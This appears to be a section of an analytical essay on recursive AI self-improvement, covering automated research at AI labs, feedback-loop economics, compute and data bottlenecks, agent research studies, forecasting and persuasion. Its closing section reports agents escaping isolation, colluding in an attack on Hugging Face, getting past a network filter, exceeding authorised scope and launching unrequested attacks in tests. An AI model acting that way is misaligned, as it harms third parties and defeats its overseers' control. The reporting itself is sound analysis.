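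Competition can favour caution too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four driverless-car companies. Waymo was careful and leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its driverless unit, while Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. The comparison shows that the fastest adopter doesn't always win, but four companies are too few to establish a rule, and a regulator, rather than competition, caused much of Cruise's setback.

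They also expect people to spend more of their time specifying what AI should do and supervising it. A Google demonstration in May 2026 fits this prediction. Google said a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google did not say how many attempts it took to produce. Some of the human effort had moved from writing the program to describing it. But they agreed that agents can now work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

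Like Charles Jones, they make an exception for deliberate harm, since an attacker does not have to reorganise an institution before using AI.

### What happened inside the AI companies

If capable AI removes its own bottlenecks, it is most likely to do so inside AI companies. They can give their staff a new model as soon as it is ready, with no customers to persuade and few regulators to satisfy.

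Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

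Overall progress sped up much less than coding output. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. But the company's September system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR later estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, with 1.3 still plausible. The gain therefore shrank at each stage between writing code and producing a better model, much as it did between writing code and releasing software on GitHub.

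OpenAI's experience was similar. Coding agents took off there in 2026, as Willison noted. In September the company said it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

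The companies expect much more. In May, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. He did not expect this in 2026, and thought it would happen first with a model well behind the best ones, because the best models cost more and depend on the work of many people.

### When the loop would sustain itself

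Automating AI research would not necessarily make progress explode, because each discovery may be harder to find than the last, and better researchers may be needed just to keep up the same pace. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how much better AI would have to speed up AI research for the acceleration to be self-sustaining. By this they mean that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

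Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency means how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch index, where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

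To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If the earlier model gave researchers no benefit and the later one made them four times as productive, each point added about 9% to their productivity, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. That is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research needs computation as well as labour.

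The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, and one of them changes the answer. The table uses the same formula and still assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain per point needed | Would a twofold uplift be enough (4% per point)? | Would a fourfold uplift be enough (9% per point)? |
|---|---|---|---|
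| 3 times | 15% | No | No |
| 3.5 times | 13% | No | No |
| 10 times | 7% | No | Yes |

The twofold uplift is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, and the fourfold uplift is Anthropic staff's estimate. The loop is therefore probably still too weak, but this conclusion depends on which estimates one trusts.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the latest rate would be 19% per point, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

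*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares feedback in AI research to the spread of an infection, with a reproduction number that shows whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle. If the number is 0.6, roughly the ratio of 9% to 15%, one unit of progress brings another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. A feedback loop with a number below 1 can therefore make progress much faster without causing runaway growth. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

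### Is computing power the limit?

In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. But AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of researchers rose a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

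How much this matters depends on whether good judgement can replace experiments. A better researcher might learn as much from ten small runs as others do from a thousand. But some improvements help only in very large models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that efficiency in the first stage of training grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Two of the co-authors had earlier tried to measure how easily labour can replace experimental computation, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

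An easy way to learn more would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved little, computing power would be the bottleneck. AI companies could also test this by giving some teams extra AI agents and others extra chips.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a shortage of data could slow self-improvement, even if AI can do the programming. Opinions differ on how much past progress came from better data rather than from using the same data more efficiently. AI can generate mathematics problems and check the answers, but it cannot generate a record of how a particular hospital handles a difficult patient.

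The loop could also improve some abilities but not others. It only requires AI to get better at AI research, much of which is programming and other tasks that a computer can score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration confined to such tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one. They acknowledge that it could spread to other tasks, for instance if AI discovered a way for models to learn continually from experience.

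Other sceptics accept that the feedback is real. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that it will not lead to a sudden takeoff, and Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that faster model development does not remove the bottlenecks in deployment.

### Two papers by AI researchers

Coding and tuning are only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do the rest. They had help from two research teams that had submitted papers to a leading AI conference but not yet published them. One paper was about controlling the personas that LLMs adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for spreadsheet-like tables no longer resembles its training data.

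An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to graphics processors and the web. Nobody had published the answers, so the agent could not find them online. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and then wrote papers reporting that nothing had worked.

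AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the project. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although each had more than half of its budget left.

Twelve of the collaborators had predicted the outcome beforehand, giving a median estimate of a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not a great surprise. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

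The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan helped lead the study, and the team disclosed that some of its core members were known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw many of the same failures, though this agent used up its budget after two days instead of leaving most of it unspent. Developers have released stronger models since then.

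The results are good evidence that AI agents' engineering skill was ahead of their research judgement by mid-2026. They also suggest how developers might close the gap. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise poor research, developers could reward agents for satisfying them, which would make open-ended research more like a checkable task. But both papers were bad, so the study could not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

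### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that, in many areas, people are already close to the best performance possible. For example, they predicted that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when those humans work in teams with simple tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

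Their reason is that even a perfect forecaster would barely beat a good one, because of what they call irreducible error. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, and one who says 60% will average 0.22.

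But the chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew enough to correctly put the same event at 95% would average less than 0.05. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, and notes that the best human forecasting has improved since the 1980s, as researchers found unusually good forecasters and better ways to combine their predictions.

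The critique *AI Is Not Normal Technology* treats both predictions as already falsified or about to be, which is premature for forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that top human forecasters still beat every LLM on its ForecastBench test, and it projected that LLMs would catch up around November 2026, give or take a year or so. Catching up would not refute the prediction, which fails only if AI does meaningfully better than trained people, including teams. Also, about half of the test's questions come from regularly updated datasets, such as share prices and temperatures, rather than from geopolitics.

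The evidence on persuasion is more damaging. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This doesn't quite contradict the wording of the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, and had pointed out that people often donate voluntarily, so they weren't changing their criteria after the fact when they excluded such cases. But if trained canvassers had been near the limit of human persuasion, AI could not have raised almost three times as much. The reason behind the prediction therefore looks wrong for at least one kind of persuasion. That kind matters for the bottleneck thesis because an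 AI that can win donations might also win votes for changing a law.

### Stronger models, stronger brakes

Greater capability can also create new delays, because a strong agent that ignores its instructions can do more than waste time. It can, for example, break into another company's computers.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the test, although they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

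On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. A week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

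These pauses affected AI research itself, where the AI Futures Project had seen no particular obstacle to using the latest models quickly. Safety limits can also restrict released models. Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking.

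Better models do not automatically reduce the caution that slows AI down. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), an early version of Astra with some safeguards switched off completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill at completing attacks rather than a greater tendency to start them, but either would be a reason for more caution.

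Public opposition can also slow AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

So far the delays have been short. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause in all progress would set them back by about a ninth of a doubling, and OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training. The company had released a newer model, GPT-6.2, by the end of November, but it could have trained that model earlier, so the release does not show whether the paused training had fully resumed.

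Competition makes longer pauses difficult. Clark reproduces a statement, signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others, that society may need the option to buy time and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In February, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A pause of years would therefore probably require rivals to agree to it or a government to impose it.
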